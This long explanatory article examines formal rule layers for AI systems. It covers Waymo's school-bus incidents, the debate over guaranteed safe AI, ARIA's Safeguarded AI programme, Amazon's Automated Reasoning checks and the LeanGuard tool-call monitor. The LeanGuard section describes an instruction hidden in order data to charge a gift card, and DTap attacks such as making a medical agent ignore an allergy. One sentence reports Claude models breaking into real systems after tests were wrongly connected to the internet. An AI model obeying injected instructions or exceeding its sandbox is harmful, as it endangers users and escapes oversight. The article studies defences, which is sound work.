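A perception error and a rule error can look the same from outside the car, but they need different repairs. Recent records of Waymo's driverless taxis include both.

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. In December 2025, Waymo filed a recall with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, because some of its cars had failed to wait. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars were stopped or stopping for the bus and then moved off before it had turned off its lights or folded in its arm. This suggests an error in the decision to leave, since the cars had already responded to the bus. A perception error is still possible, because a car could have lost sight of the signals while it waited.

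A human clearly made the perception error in an incident in Austin, Texas, on January 12, 2026. The NTSB reports that a Waymo car stopped and prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether there was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed. Even with a perfect rule about school buses, the car would still have passed. Asking a person is a sensible fallback when a network is uncertain, but the person's answer is another input that can be wrong.

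In November 2026, two months after Waymo finished installing the recall's software fix, NHTSA began to examine whether the fix was adequate. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that, according to the agency, most of the incidents it had identified took place after the fix. NHTSA has not reached a finding, and Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

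Some records don't separate detection errors from response errors. An earlier Waymo recall concerned collisions with gates and chains. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* attributes them to how the software detected the object or how it responded, without separating the cases. Engineers need to know which error occurred, because better training images won't fix a bad rule.

### Guaranteed safe AI

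A proof about the rule layer would be more useful if it also covered the world outside the car, including the ways its sensors fail. Dalrymple and colleagues propose to build AI systems around such proofs, an approach they call guaranteed safe AI. It has three parts:

- A **world model** describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, including what the designers don't know.
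- A **safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
- A **verifier** checks that the system meets the specification according to the world model, and produces a proof that others can inspect.

The car's world model would describe how the brakes work, how pedestrians move and how often the detectors fail. Like the model of flight in the drone proofs, it lets the verifier check outcomes as well as commands. The specification might set a maximum probability of hitting someone. Dalrymple and colleagues want society to choose such limits, ideally through collective deliberation.

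Instead of promising zero risk, the guarantee can give a proven upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate of that limit that becomes more reliable with more computation. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this goal to progress in bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better engineering theory later reduced the failure rate to below 0.4 percent per decade.

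In the two-detector calculation, the guarantee depends on how the world model treats shared failures. If the model assumes that the detectors fail independently, the verifier can prove that the fleet will miss an average of at most 0.1 pedestrians in 10 million encounters. If the model includes a 5 percent overlap in failures, the limit is about 50. Both proofs are valid, but the verifier can't determine which model matches real weather and pedestrians.

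### Can anyone model the world well enough?

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that mathematical proofs apply to systems of symbols and never to the physical world. One of his examples is the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers used formal verification to show that the program would not fail because of bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20 percent of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80 percent of that risk.

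He also doubts that anyone could build the models that the most serious threats require, or supply the data for them. In 2022, a leading simulation of a single, unusually simple cell covered 20 minutes of its life. Predicting how a new virus affects a person would mean simulating trillions of cells for years. Bridge engineers use models, he says, but they don't call the resulting estimates guarantees.

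In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds makes a related objection. Someone still has to show that the world model matches reality, so he says the proposal has "just moved" the original safety problem "around a bit". He would rather spend the effort working out directly what could go wrong.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* accepts that every guarantee concerns a model, but argues that a model can be reliable without being exact. For example, a safety proof may need only an upper limit on a temperature, such as 50 degrees, rather than a precise prediction. A model that provides such limits is called a sound overapproximation, because it includes everything the real system can do and perhaps some things it can't. It also needs less data about the starting conditions. During operation, a monitor can compare the model's predictions with sensor readings and switch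 to a backup controller if they don't match.

Some of Dickson's examples also require more than the proposal does. One reader of his essay points out that proving a DNA synthesiser can't produce certain known pathogens doesn't require simulating a human body.

The reply is strong in the case of the Tempe crash. A world model could have allowed for any object, whatever its label, to move at walking pace in any direction. Herzberg was walking, so her path into the car's lane would have been among the possibilities from the first detection. A monitor could also have detected that an object the software predicted to be stationary kept changing position. However, a car with this model would slow down for many things that never move, and Uber delayed emergency braking because it feared unnecessary manoeuvres.

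The reply is much weaker when no sensor detects the pedestrian, because a monitor can't compare a prediction with a missing observation. Under the safest assumption, that an undetected person could be anywhere, the car could never move. A less extreme model needs an estimate of how often the detectors fail together, which has to come from tests on real roads. Engineers can then use proofs to extend what they learn from those tests, but not to replace the tests.

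The proponents have the better argument for well-understood quantities such as braking distance and walking speed, but Dickson's doubts are more convincing for perception and for harms that depend on how people will respond.

### What happened to the UK programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government funding body, is spending £59 million on the Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple originally directed. The programme's aims in 2024 were to demonstrate guaranteed safe AI in safety-critical settings and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its actions against a world model.

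The programme has since moved away from both aims. In late 2025, ARIA cancelled a plan to fund specialised AI systems for this work. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models were improving faster than he expected and would probably gain many of the necessary abilities anyway. The £18 million set aside for the plan went to software tools for writing and checking proofs.

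Ammann's programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, revised in May 2026, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. Ammann has taken over as director from Dalrymple, who remains a technical adviser. The programme will end in late 2027.

ARIA has also dropped a planned second round of funding for systems that control physical processes, but existing projects will run to completion. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the current focus is cybersecurity, where eight projects share £22 million to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. Ammann still hopes to return to physical systems such as energy grids and medical devices as the tools mature.

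ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress, so the change doesn't show that world models for physical systems are impossible. But the programme will now provide less evidence on that question than originally planned. One of Dalrymple's ideas for a first demonstration is a formally verified firewall, a program that controls which data can enter a network. A firewall's input is exact bits, so its designers can define a forbidden message precisely, which nobody can do for a pedestrian in a camera image.

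## Can formal rules govern language models and their actions?

Formal rules give much stronger guarantees about a language model's actions than about its answers. A program can check exactly whether an AI agent is about to refund an order to a card that isn't on the customer's account. It can't check medical advice in the same way, because a rule about advice concerns what the words mean. Some system first has to translate the words into logic, and the translation can be wrong.

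### From a written policy to a verdict

Most systems that check a model's answers have three steps. Take an invented painkiller policy: "A single dose is at most 15 mg per kilogram of body weight and never more than 1,000 mg. Doses must be at least six hours apart."

First, a language model translates the policy into variables and rules. This is autoformalisation, the automatic translation of natural-language text into formal logic. Here the result is one rule, under which a dose is allowed exactly when all three conditions hold:

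- dose ≤ 15 × weight
- dose ≤ 1,000
- hours since last dose ≥ 6

Next, a language model translates the answer. Suppose a parent asks whether she can give 600 mg to her daughter, who weighs 40 kg and had her last dose seven hours ago, and a chatbot replies that this is fine. The translation has three premises (weight = 40, hours = 7, dose = 600) and a conclusion (the dose is allowed).

Finally, an SMT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all be true together, searches for a case in which the policy and the premises hold but the conclusion is false. It finds none, since 15 × 40 = 600, so the answer follows from the policy.

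Now suppose the parent gives the weight as 88, meaning pounds, and the chatbot approves 1,000 mg. If the translation records weight = 88, the solver treats it as kilograms, correctly calculates a limit of 1,320 mg for that weight, applies the cap of 1,000 mg and confirms the chatbot's answer. But the girl weighs about 40 kg, so her limit is 600 mg.

A better solver wouldn't help, because the solver made no mistake. Repeatable inference wouldn't help either, because the translator would misread the weight the same way every time. *VeriCoT* (2025) describes a system that translates each step of a model's reasoning and checks it with a solver, and acknowledges the same limit. The system can prove that the translated reasoning follows from its premises, but it can't guarantee that the original text or the premises are correct.

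### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells this design as Automated Reasoning checks. A customer uploads a policy document, and the service translates it into logic once. It then translates each answer with several language models and compares the translations. There are seven possible verdicts.

| Verdict | Meaning | Example under the dosage policy |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The claim follows from the policy and the stated facts | "She weighs 40 kg and had her last dose seven hours ago, so she can have 600 mg" |
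| Invalid | The claim contradicts them | "She weighs 40 kg, so she can have 900 mg" |
| Satisfiable | The claim may be true or false, depending on facts not stated | "She weighs 40 kg, so she can have 600 mg" |
| Impossible | The stated facts contradict the policy | "Since 900 mg is allowed at 40 kg, she can have it now" |
| Translation ambiguous | The translations disagree | "She weighs 88, so she can have 1,000 mg", if only some of the models assume pounds |
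| No translations | The policy has no variables for the claim | "The tablets taste of orange" |
| Too complex | The text or its translation is too long | A very long answer |

The solver is most useful when rules interact. In *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, An, Bayless and colleagues give the example of a park with a low-season price, a senior discount, a processing fee, a tax and cheap credits. A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough to enter. Entry costs $35.75 without credits, and two language models from 2025 accepted the answer "no". The solver found that the senior does have enough, because buying 15 credits reduces the discount but brings the total down to $35.34.

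A Valid verdict covers only what the policy's variables capture. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* warns that the service might accept "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note" if no variable records whether a note is fake. The service also returns its findings without blocking anything, so the customer's own software must show the answer, rewrite it or ask for more information.

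Some developers put the translated rules into the model's prompt instead. *VERAFI* (Akinfaderin and Subramanian, 2026) did this for questions about company accounts, and the rules raised factual correctness by 4.3 percentage points, to 94.7 percent. But rules in a prompt are soft constraints, since the model can still break them and no later step checks the answer.

### What "99%" measures

AWS announced the service's general release in August 2025 in *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy*. The announcement does not define "verification accuracy" or name the data behind the figure. Three months later, Bayless, Buliani and colleagues reported in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (2025) that the method "exceeds 99% soundness". The 2026 version of that study, by An and colleagues, gives the full results.

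Strictly, a sound verifier never approves anything false, but this study uses "soundness" for a measured rate, 1 minus the share of all decisions that were wrong approvals. The researchers started from 391 questions about 59 policy documents, with human-written answers. They made wrong answers by removing a condition, reversing the claim or merging contradictory conditions. This produced 377 correct and 186 incorrect items, and the service judged each three times.

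The service approved 10 of 558 incorrect answers (1.8 percent) and only 169 of 1,131 correct ones (about 15 percent). Soundness was 99.4 percent, since 10 of all 1,689 decisions were wrong approvals.

Soundness alone is a poor measure of a checker's quality. A checker that approves nothing scores 100 percent, as An and colleagues acknowledge, so they also report the share of correct answers that the checker confirms. Soundness also depends on the chatbot's accuracy. If a chatbot is right 99 percent of the time, a checker that approves every answer has 99 percent soundness.

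The table compares several methods on the same data.

| Method | Soundness | Incorrect answers approved | Correct answers confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's checks, three translations must agree | 99.4% | 1.8% | 14.9% |
| Amazon's checks, two of three must agree | 99.2% | 2.5% | 16.9% |
| Amazon's checks, one translation | 98.4% | 4.8% | 28.0% |
| Three language-model judges must agree | 98.2% | 5.4% | 32.4% |
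| One language-model judge with extended reasoning | 97.1% | 8.8% | 55.0% |
| LINC, an earlier neurosymbolic system | 99.9% | 0.2% | 6.6% |

With one translation, the solver did about as well as three language models that judged the answers directly. Most of the later improvement came from approving fewer answers, and the study doesn't show how the judges would perform if they were equally cautious. The solver's other advantage is that it lists the rules behind each verdict, so a person can check them.

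Requiring three translations to agree reduced wrong approvals much less than it would have if the errors had been independent. Three independent translations, each with a 4.8 percent error rate, would all be wrong about 0.01 percent of the time, but the measured rate was 1.8 percent. The models probably misread some sentences in the same way. They also share one translated policy, which nobody had corrected in this test.

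### How many wrong answers get through

The number of wrong answers that reach users depends on how many wrong answers the chatbot produces. Suppose it gives a million answers, 100,000 of them wrong, and the checker passes 1 percent of the wrong ones. Then 1,000 wrong answers reach users, each marked as approved.

Here is the same calculation with the rates that An and colleagues measured.

| Wrong answers per million | Wrong answers approved | Correct answers confirmed | Share of approvals that are wrong |
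|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 5,400 | 104,300 | 4.9% |
| 100,000 | 1,800 | 134,100 | 1.3% |
| 10,000 | 180 | 147,510 | 0.12% |

In the middle row, approved answers are much more reliable than unchecked ones, 10 percent of which are wrong. But the checker doesn't approve about 864,000 answers, nearly 766,000 of which are correct. The checker does little to protect users if the company shows them these answers anyway, but sending every unapproved answer to staff would require many employees.

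An and colleagues suggest that a language model could instead rewrite each unconfirmed answer using the solver's feedback. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of rewriting raised the share of Valid answers from 9 to 46 percent. Most of the gain came from answers that had left out a condition. Rewriting also gives a wrong answer more chances to pass. A separate test allowed up to ten rounds on 14 questions that the documents didn't answer. The service eventually approved an answer to one of them, while the four other methods approved answers to between 9 and 14.

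These rates may not carry over to real chatbots, which make more kinds of mistakes than deleting a condition. Averages also hide repeated errors. If the translated dosage policy omits the lower maximum dose for patients with liver disease, the checker will approve too high a dose for every such patient who asks.

### How people can check machine-written rules

A formal rule can pass automated checks and still be wrong. *NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) describes a system trained to translate engineering requirements into temporal logic, the kind of logic used for the water-tank shield. Software confirmed that 86 percent of the resulting rules were neither self-contradictory nor true in every case, but only 28 percent had the same meaning as the reference rule. The system is built on Flan-T5-XL, a small model from 2022, so newer models may well translate better, but those two checks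 still couldn't distinguish a correct rule from a plausible wrong one.

Another automatic check translates the logic back into English, translates that English into logic again and compares the two logical versions. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett tested this on Texas transport and wildlife law in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*. Agreement is evidence of a faithful translation, but the method can miss an error in the first translation. If that translation records 88 pounds as 88 kilograms, the English version will repeat the error, and the second translation will match the first. A parent who read the English version might notice the mistake.

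People are also needed where the policy itself is unclear. An and colleagues had people correct the translation of Ryanair's refund policy. The policy first refuses refunds to anyone who didn't travel on a flight that operated, then lists exceptions, such as passengers whom the airline refused to board. The translation did not mark these as exceptions. When an answer correctly told such a passenger to expect a refund, the service returned Impossible and listed the two conflicting rules, which showed the reviewers what to fix. Other problems could not be resolved from the text. For example, the policy offers refunds for delays of five hours or more, but only the airline can settle whether a passenger who waited and flew can claim one.

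The corrections took several hours of work. Wrong approvals fell from 2 in 62 decisions to none, and the share of correct answers confirmed rose from 25 to 45.5 percent. However, the reviewers had used some of the test questions while making corrections. Only 18 of the 62 answers were incorrect, so the result shows only that the rate of wrong approvals among incorrect answers is probably below about 15 percent.

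The liver-disease omission is harder to find than Ryanair's, because a missing rule contradicts nothing. To find it, a reviewer needs to see everything the policy permits. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2026) presents PolicySummarizer, a tool that shows this for access-control policies, the files that determine who can read which data in a cloud service.

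PolicySummarizer first computes an exact pattern that matches every file the policy makes accessible. These patterns are often unreadable. For a musician who wants to publish some songs and lyrics, the exact pattern has more than 4,000 characters. A language model then writes a shorter pattern. In the musician's case, this pattern fits on one line and permits MP3 files in one folder and text files in another. PolicySummarizer counts how many file names both patterns match and divides by the number that at least one of them matches. If the result is below a threshold the user chooses, it shows the exact pattern instead.

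Vatsa and colleagues tested the tool on 41 graduate students and software engineers, who answered each question first from the raw policy files and then with the tool's summary.

| Question | Correct from raw files | Correct with summary |
|---|---|---|
| Which files does this policy make accessible? | 61.0% | 100% |
| Name one accessible file outside the intended folder | 70.7% | 85.4% |
| Which files does the new version add? | 43.9% | 95.1% |
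| Which files does the new version remove? | 39.0% | 92.7% |

The last two questions were about a policy that someone had rewritten without changing its effect, so the right answer to both was "none". Most people looking at the raw files thought something had changed.

Everyone used the raw files first, so some of the improvement could come from seeing each policy twice. Vatsa and colleagues estimate that with practice alone, about 28 of the 41 people would have answered the hardest question correctly, compared with the 38 who did. A program that compares policies could also have proved that the two versions were equivalent. File names are easy to summarise because a pattern can describe them completely. A summary of a hospital's prescribing policy would be much longer.

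The threshold also matters for safety, because a short pattern that matches 99 percent of the right files could still hide the one folder that should have stayed private. Vatsa and colleagues recommend requiring an exact match for important reviews, though the comparison covers only names up to a fixed length.

Asking a language model to explain the policy is a weaker check. In the same study, the reasoning models gave consistent explanations but correctly predicted whether a policy would allow a request only 59 to 68 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Those models, including Grok 3, are now old.

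### Rules for tool calls

An agent's actions need much less translation. An agent acts by calling tools, which are programs that do things such as issue refunds or change bookings. Each call specifies the tool and its input values, such as an order number and a payment card. A monitor can compare these values with a database, just as a car's monitor compares a command with a speed and a distance.

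*LeanGuard* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, November 2026) describes a monitor of this kind. Its policies are written in Lean, a programming language that can also express proofs for a computer to check. Suppose a shop's agent is exchanging an item, and an attacker has hidden an instruction in the order data to charge the price difference to a gift card. LeanGuard blocks the call because the card isn't on the customer's account and the customer hasn't confirmed this exact exchange. Rules can also refer to earlier events, for example by allowing the agent to change an order only after looking it up. If the data needed to check a rule is missing, LeanGuard blocks the call.

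The researchers proved that, for any policy and any history of events, the monitor's decision matches the policy's logical meaning, but they did not prove that the policy is right. A language model drafted the rules from the written policies, and people reviewed and corrected the drafts. The final version has 45 rules for 43 tools.

The main test used 278 customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which a language model plays the customer of a shop, an airline or a telephone company. Five Qwen models attempted each task without a guard, with a guard that only blocked tool calls, and with a guard that also gave the reason for blocking them.

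| | No guard | Blocks calls | Blocks calls and gives the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden calls that took effect | At least 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Attempts a language-model judge flagged for a violation | 9.7% | 5.6% | 6.5% |

The zeros follow from the design, since LeanGuard runs only the calls it approves, so the test is more informative about task completion. Blocking calls without giving a reason significantly reduced completion, while the smaller drop with reasons could be due to chance. Agents given a reason were more likely to do what was missing, such as asking the customer to confirm, and then repeat the call successfully.

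The judge flagged some attempts even with the guard. Some of these flags were errors, because the judge had no access to the database. Others involved requirements missing from the formal policy, such as a limit on the total extra data a customer can buy.

A second test used DTap, a set of attacks that try to trick agents into harmful actions. Direct attacks succeeded 57.9 percent of the time without the guard and 5.9 percent with it. But in this test the guard let agents read data but not change it, so success on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1 to 12.5 percent. The telephone-company tasks are a fairer comparison because they rarely require changes. On those tasks, the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1 to 2.4 percent, and success on legitimate tasks stayed at about 75 percent.

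LeanGuard's guarantee depends on the policy, the database and the record of what the customer agreed to. That record can again depend on translation from natural language. In the experiments, a language model read the conversation and decided whether the customer had confirmed, and it made some mistakes, such as recording an approval without the spending limit the customer had set. A real shop could avoid this by showing the customer a button that approves one specific transaction.

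Every action that matters must also go through the monitor, because a rule at the tool boundary can't stop an action that bypasses it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) shows how such an assumption can fail. A misconfiguration had connected supposedly isolated tests to the internet, and Claude models broke into real systems.

### Rules that need judgement

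Some policies for agents require judgement. For example, a support agent might have to pass a customer to a human once the customer has raised the same unresolved problem three times. Counting the complaints is easy, but deciding whether "it still won't load" repeats an earlier one requires understanding the conversation.

*SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, October 2026) splits such policies into parts. Small language models answer narrow questions, such as whether two messages raise the same problem, and ordinary code does the counting and combines the answers. Stronger models write this program, generate test cases where it might depart from the policy, and revise it when it gets them wrong.

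Mazza and Levi tested the programs on four tasks, using examples labelled by people. The first two were to apply the rule about repeated complaints and to check whether a research plan within a very long record of an agent's work used only the available tools. The other two were to check an automated critic of fitness messages and to identify which parts of a financial dashboard a user meant. The table gives accuracy for the first three tasks and, for the dashboard task, the overlap between the chosen parts and the correct ones.

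| Task | GPT-5.4-nano given the whole policy | GPT-5.4-nano with SCOPE | GPT-5.5 given the whole policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated complaints | 56% | 82% | 89% |
| Research plans | 59% | 87% | 89% |
| Fitness messages | 60% | 85% | 94% |
| Dashboard | 38% | 78% | 82% |

With SCOPE, a small, cheap model performed nearly as well as a much larger one on three of the four tasks. SCOPE's verdicts were also more stable. Over five runs of the dashboard task, SCOPE programs on two open-weight models changed their verdict on 5 to 7 percent of the examples, compared with 37 percent for GPT-5.5.

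These scores measure how often SCOPE classifies an example correctly, not whether an agent guarded by SCOPE would complete more tasks or break fewer rules. Between 13 and 18 percent of its verdicts are wrong on the first three tasks, so SCOPE is much better suited to finding conversations for a person to review than to being the only barrier against a dangerous action. Its verdicts depend on the small models answering correctly and the stronger model interpreting the policy correctly, and Mazza and Levi describe formal verification of such programs as an open problem.

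### Rules about meaning

"Give no harmful advice" is harder still. A developer could prove that software follows the rule "if the advice is harmful, block it", but the proof would provide little assurance because a language model or a person would still have to decide what is harmful. As in the pedestrian problem, a network has to recognise the symbol, which here is "harmful".

In all 289 DTap attacks that still succeeded against LeanGuard, the agent changed nothing through its tools, and the harm was in what it wrote. For example, 26 percent of direct attacks meant to make a medical agent ignore a patient's allergy succeeded.

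Even a true and correctly translated statement can mislead. Suppose the dosage policy allows the girl 600 mg but not 1,000 mg. In logic, an "or" statement is true if either part is true, so a solver would confirm "600 mg is allowed or 1,000 mg is allowed." A parent told that her daughter "can have 600 mg or 1,000 mg" would think both doses were safe. Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026), in *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*, argue that logic-based checkers will always miss claims like this, because people routinely infer more than a sentence logically implies. They propose that language models, which tend to make the same inferences as people, should check the solver's output for misleading claims. This could catch more errors, but it provides no guarantee.

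The distinction between actions and meaning also applies to individual tools. A tool that cancels a booking has one clear effect. A tool that sends an email has an exact recipient, but the message could say anything. A tool that runs any command on a computer is harder to check, because a monitor often can't determine what a command will do. LeanGuard blocked 2,728 calls to run commands in the DTap test for that reason.

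Developers can therefore make more rules exact by giving agents narrower tools. A hospital could require its model to enter the drug, dose, unit and patient number in a form, and grammar-constrained decoding can guarantee that every field is present. Ordinary code would then take the patient's weight in kilograms from the medical record and apply the 15 mg limit, without having to translate a sentence. The form wouldn't stop the model from choosing the wrong drug.

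## What do rule layers cost in capability and engineering work?

The hardest part of building a rule layer is usually deciding exactly what the rules should require. Rules can make a system less capable by forbidding good actions, or more capable by passing precisely defined problems to software that solves them exactly. Better neural networks weaken the case for rules about vague matters such as courtesy much more than the case for rules about distances and speeds, which a small program can check.

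### From a sentence to a rule

Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2021) recorded this work for an aircraft engine controller in *FRETting about Requirements*. An aerospace company gave them 14 requirements in English and 20 outline test cases. They rewrote the requirements in FRET, a NASA tool that translates sentences into temporal logic. Each sentence must follow a fixed pattern that states the condition, the component, what the component shall do, and when.

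One requirement applied "under sensor faults, while tracking pilot commands". In the first draft, "sensor faults" was a yes-or-no symbol, so the researchers had to ask what counted as a fault. They settled on a reading that is missing or too far from its normal value. In meetings with the company, they also learned when each requirement should start and stop applying, which the English text had left out.

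Timing was easy to get wrong. The 14 first drafts specified no timing, so FRET applied its default, "eventually". An engine could run too fast for an hour, then slow down, and still meet the draft rule on maximum shaft speed. The 28 more detailed rules that followed all specify how long the requirement must hold.

The work took ten months of monthly hour-long meetings, plus extra meetings when needed and work between meetings. Even so, one detailed rule differs from the test case behind it. The test case covers readings at most R percent from normal, while the rule applies to readings more than R percent away. The company's engineers reviewed the rules and were confident in them, so they may have intended the change. A proof that the controller obeys the rule wouldn't show whether they did.

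Later edits were also slow, because many rules repeated the same conditions and the researchers had to change each copy by hand. *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025) describes similar projects for a lung ventilator, an inspection rover and a robot that grasps spent rocket stages.

The number of rules is a poor measure of the engineering effort. Katz and colleagues checked ten properties of ACAS Xu in 2017, the engine controller had 42 rules in 2021, and LeanGuard had 45 in 2026. ROAD-R had 243 in 2022, but many only ruled out contradictory labels.

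### A broken-down car beside a solid line

Traffic law provides ready-made rules, but following them strictly can leave a vehicle stuck. *An ontology-based approach to relax traffic regulation for autonomous vehicle assistance* (2012) gives the example of a driver behind a broken-down car, with a sidewalk on one side and a solid line on the other. If she obeyed the law strictly, she could wait for hours. A human driver would wait a while, check for oncoming traffic and cross the line. Nobody would blame her, and a police officer might even tell her to do it.

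Some laws state their own exceptions. Britain's Highway Code lets drivers cross a solid white line, if necessary and if it is safe, to pass a stationary vehicle. If engineers left out "if necessary", an automated car could overtake a queue at a red light, because those cars are also stationary. To include it, they need a symbol such as "broken down", and the perception software has to recognise a broken-down vehicle.

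*Connecting the Dots* (2023) describes a motion planner that uses six rules to decide whether a car may cross a line. When several rules apply, the planner follows the one with the highest priority number.

| Priority | Situation | May the car cross? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Dashed line | Yes |
| 0 | Solid line | No |
| 1 | Dashed line on the car's left | No |
| 2 | The same, with an object less than 20 m ahead | Yes |
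| 3 | Dashed line on the left, with an oncoming vehicle less than 50 m away | No |
| 4 | Dashed line, with a pedestrian or cyclist crossing the road | No |

These rules let the car pass a broken-down vehicle if the line is dashed. If the line is solid, only the second row applies, and the car waits indefinitely.

The obvious repair, copying the priority 2 rule for solid lines, would also require engineers to extend the rules at priorities 3 and 4. Those rules mention only dashed lines, so without the extension the car would have permission to cross a solid line in front of an oncoming vehicle. The planner also steers away from nearby objects, which gives the car some protection beyond the table.

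The thresholds need checking as well, because the same rule can be too strict in one situation and too lax in another. An oncoming vehicle at 20 m/s covers 50 metres in 2.5 seconds, which is less time than a car needs to pull out from a standstill, pass another car and return to its lane.

*Towards Neuro-symbolic Causal Rule Synthesis, Verification, and Evaluation* (Rehan, Ghahremani and Adriano, 2026) describes a long-standing weakness of rule-based systems, in which a minor change can force revisions to many connected rules. The experts who keep track of those rules become a bottleneck.

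Defeasible logic reduces the rewriting because a general rule holds unless a stronger one overrides it, so engineers can add an exception without changing the general rule. Someone still has to think of the exception and decide how strong it is. *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) includes a proposal to use defeasible logic for Queensland's overtaking rules.

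### When no action obeys every rule

Suppose one rule requires a car to stay in its lane and another requires it to leave a certain clearance beside a stopped vehicle. If the lane is too narrow to pass with that clearance, the car can obey both rules only by never passing.

A rulebook ranks the rules so that, when they conflict, the car breaks the least important one. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019) tested both rankings of clearance and lane-keeping for a car passing a stationary vehicle. The car crossed the lane boundary when clearance ranked higher, and stayed in its lane but passed too close when lane-keeping ranked higher.

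Some rankings are moral choices. In another of these experiments, a vehicle was driving towards the car in the car's lane. At first, the car's best option was to swerve and hit a vehicle in the opposite lane, because that gave it more distance to slow down. Once the designers ranked collisions that were the car's fault as worse than those caused by others, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle coming towards it. The new ranking avoided blame but made the expected impact faster, a trade-off that engineers shouldn't decide on alone.

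A fixed ranking can also leave a car stuck. *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) ranks six rules, with avoiding collisions first, then not crossing solid lines, then not crossing dashed lines, and obeying speed limits last. In one scenario, the planner crossed a solid line to overtake on the shoulder. In another, it stopped the car because breaking the minimum-speed rule ranked as less serious than changing lanes. Behind a broken-down car, the same ranking would favour waiting, however long the wait. The planner could cross after a reasonable time, as a human driver would, only if a rule's importance changed during the wait.

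Software can help find conflicts between traffic rules before a car meets them. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) proposes turning each rule into a timed automaton, a diagram of states with clocks, and running several together to find conflicts. People must then decide what should happen in each one. A set of 243 rules has 29,403 pairs and about 2.4 million groups of three, although most will never conflict.

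### Laws written for human readers

German law requires drivers to keep a "sufficient" distance from the car in front. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) describes how researchers made this requirement precise with the help of legal experts and court rulings. One source was a German rule of thumb that the gap in metres should be half the speed in kilometres per hour.

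At 72 km/h, the rule of thumb gives 36 metres, but in the earlier example the formula from Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues required 40.4 metres for a car with weak brakes. Such a car could follow the rule of thumb and still hit the car in front in the worst case. Engineers therefore have to check legal compliance and physical safety separately.

Speed limits are already numbers, but police often tolerate drivers slightly exceeding them. *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law* (McLachlan, Neil and colleagues, 2021) translated UK road rules into Boolean logic and, according to Manas and colleagues, allowed a 5 percent tolerance. The paper examined whether the driver-assistance systems in three production cars could follow 23 of the rules.

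Rules for manufacturers are much easier to formalise than rules for drivers. A braking standard specifies measurable properties, while a driver must show "due care and attention". Some driving rules also make little sense for a machine. Under the Highway Code, drivers should use their mirrors throughout the journey, but an automated car may have rear-facing sensors instead. Drivers must also make sure that children wear seat belts, and legislators will have to decide who takes over that duty when nobody is driving.

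A rule that looks complete can still be wrong. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of the rule that the car with the green light has right of way. Under their principle that "right of way is given, not taken", that car should still brake if another car entered on red and is stuck in the junction.

Existing rule sets cover only part of the law. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) supplied a set for dual carriageways and stated that no consistent set had previously existed for any driving domain. Five years later, Manas and colleagues found that most research still covered only a subset of traffic rules, such as those for motorways or simple traffic signals. They call it daunting to encode one country's full traffic code and keep it up to date. Covering more jurisdictions adds work because their laws differ. For example,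 turning right on red is legal in most US states but illegal in some countries.

Language models could draft and update the rules, but the rules would be subject to the same translation errors as any written policy. In Rehan and colleagues' system, a language model breaks a goal such as "respond correctly to a sudden obstacle" into conditions, merges duplicates and translates the result into logic. A solver then checks for contradictions and violations of stated safety requirements. The researchers have tried the system on two driving scenarios. The language model also judges which conditions are necessary and sufficient, so the solver could miss an exception that the model left out.

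Another option is to leave rare exceptions to a person. German law requires a technical supervisor who can enable or deactivate an autonomous car's manoeuvres from outside, according to the Library of Congress (2021). The supervisor could let a stuck car cross the line. But the operator then has to pay for staff around the clock, and people can give the wrong permission, as Waymo's remote assistant did in the Austin school-bus incident.

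### When rules raise accuracy

A rule layer can lower a system's performance, as some shields did. Exact constraints can be slow to compute, and repeatable inference often slows a shared server. However, symbolic software can outperform a neural network and use less energy on tasks with an exact structure.

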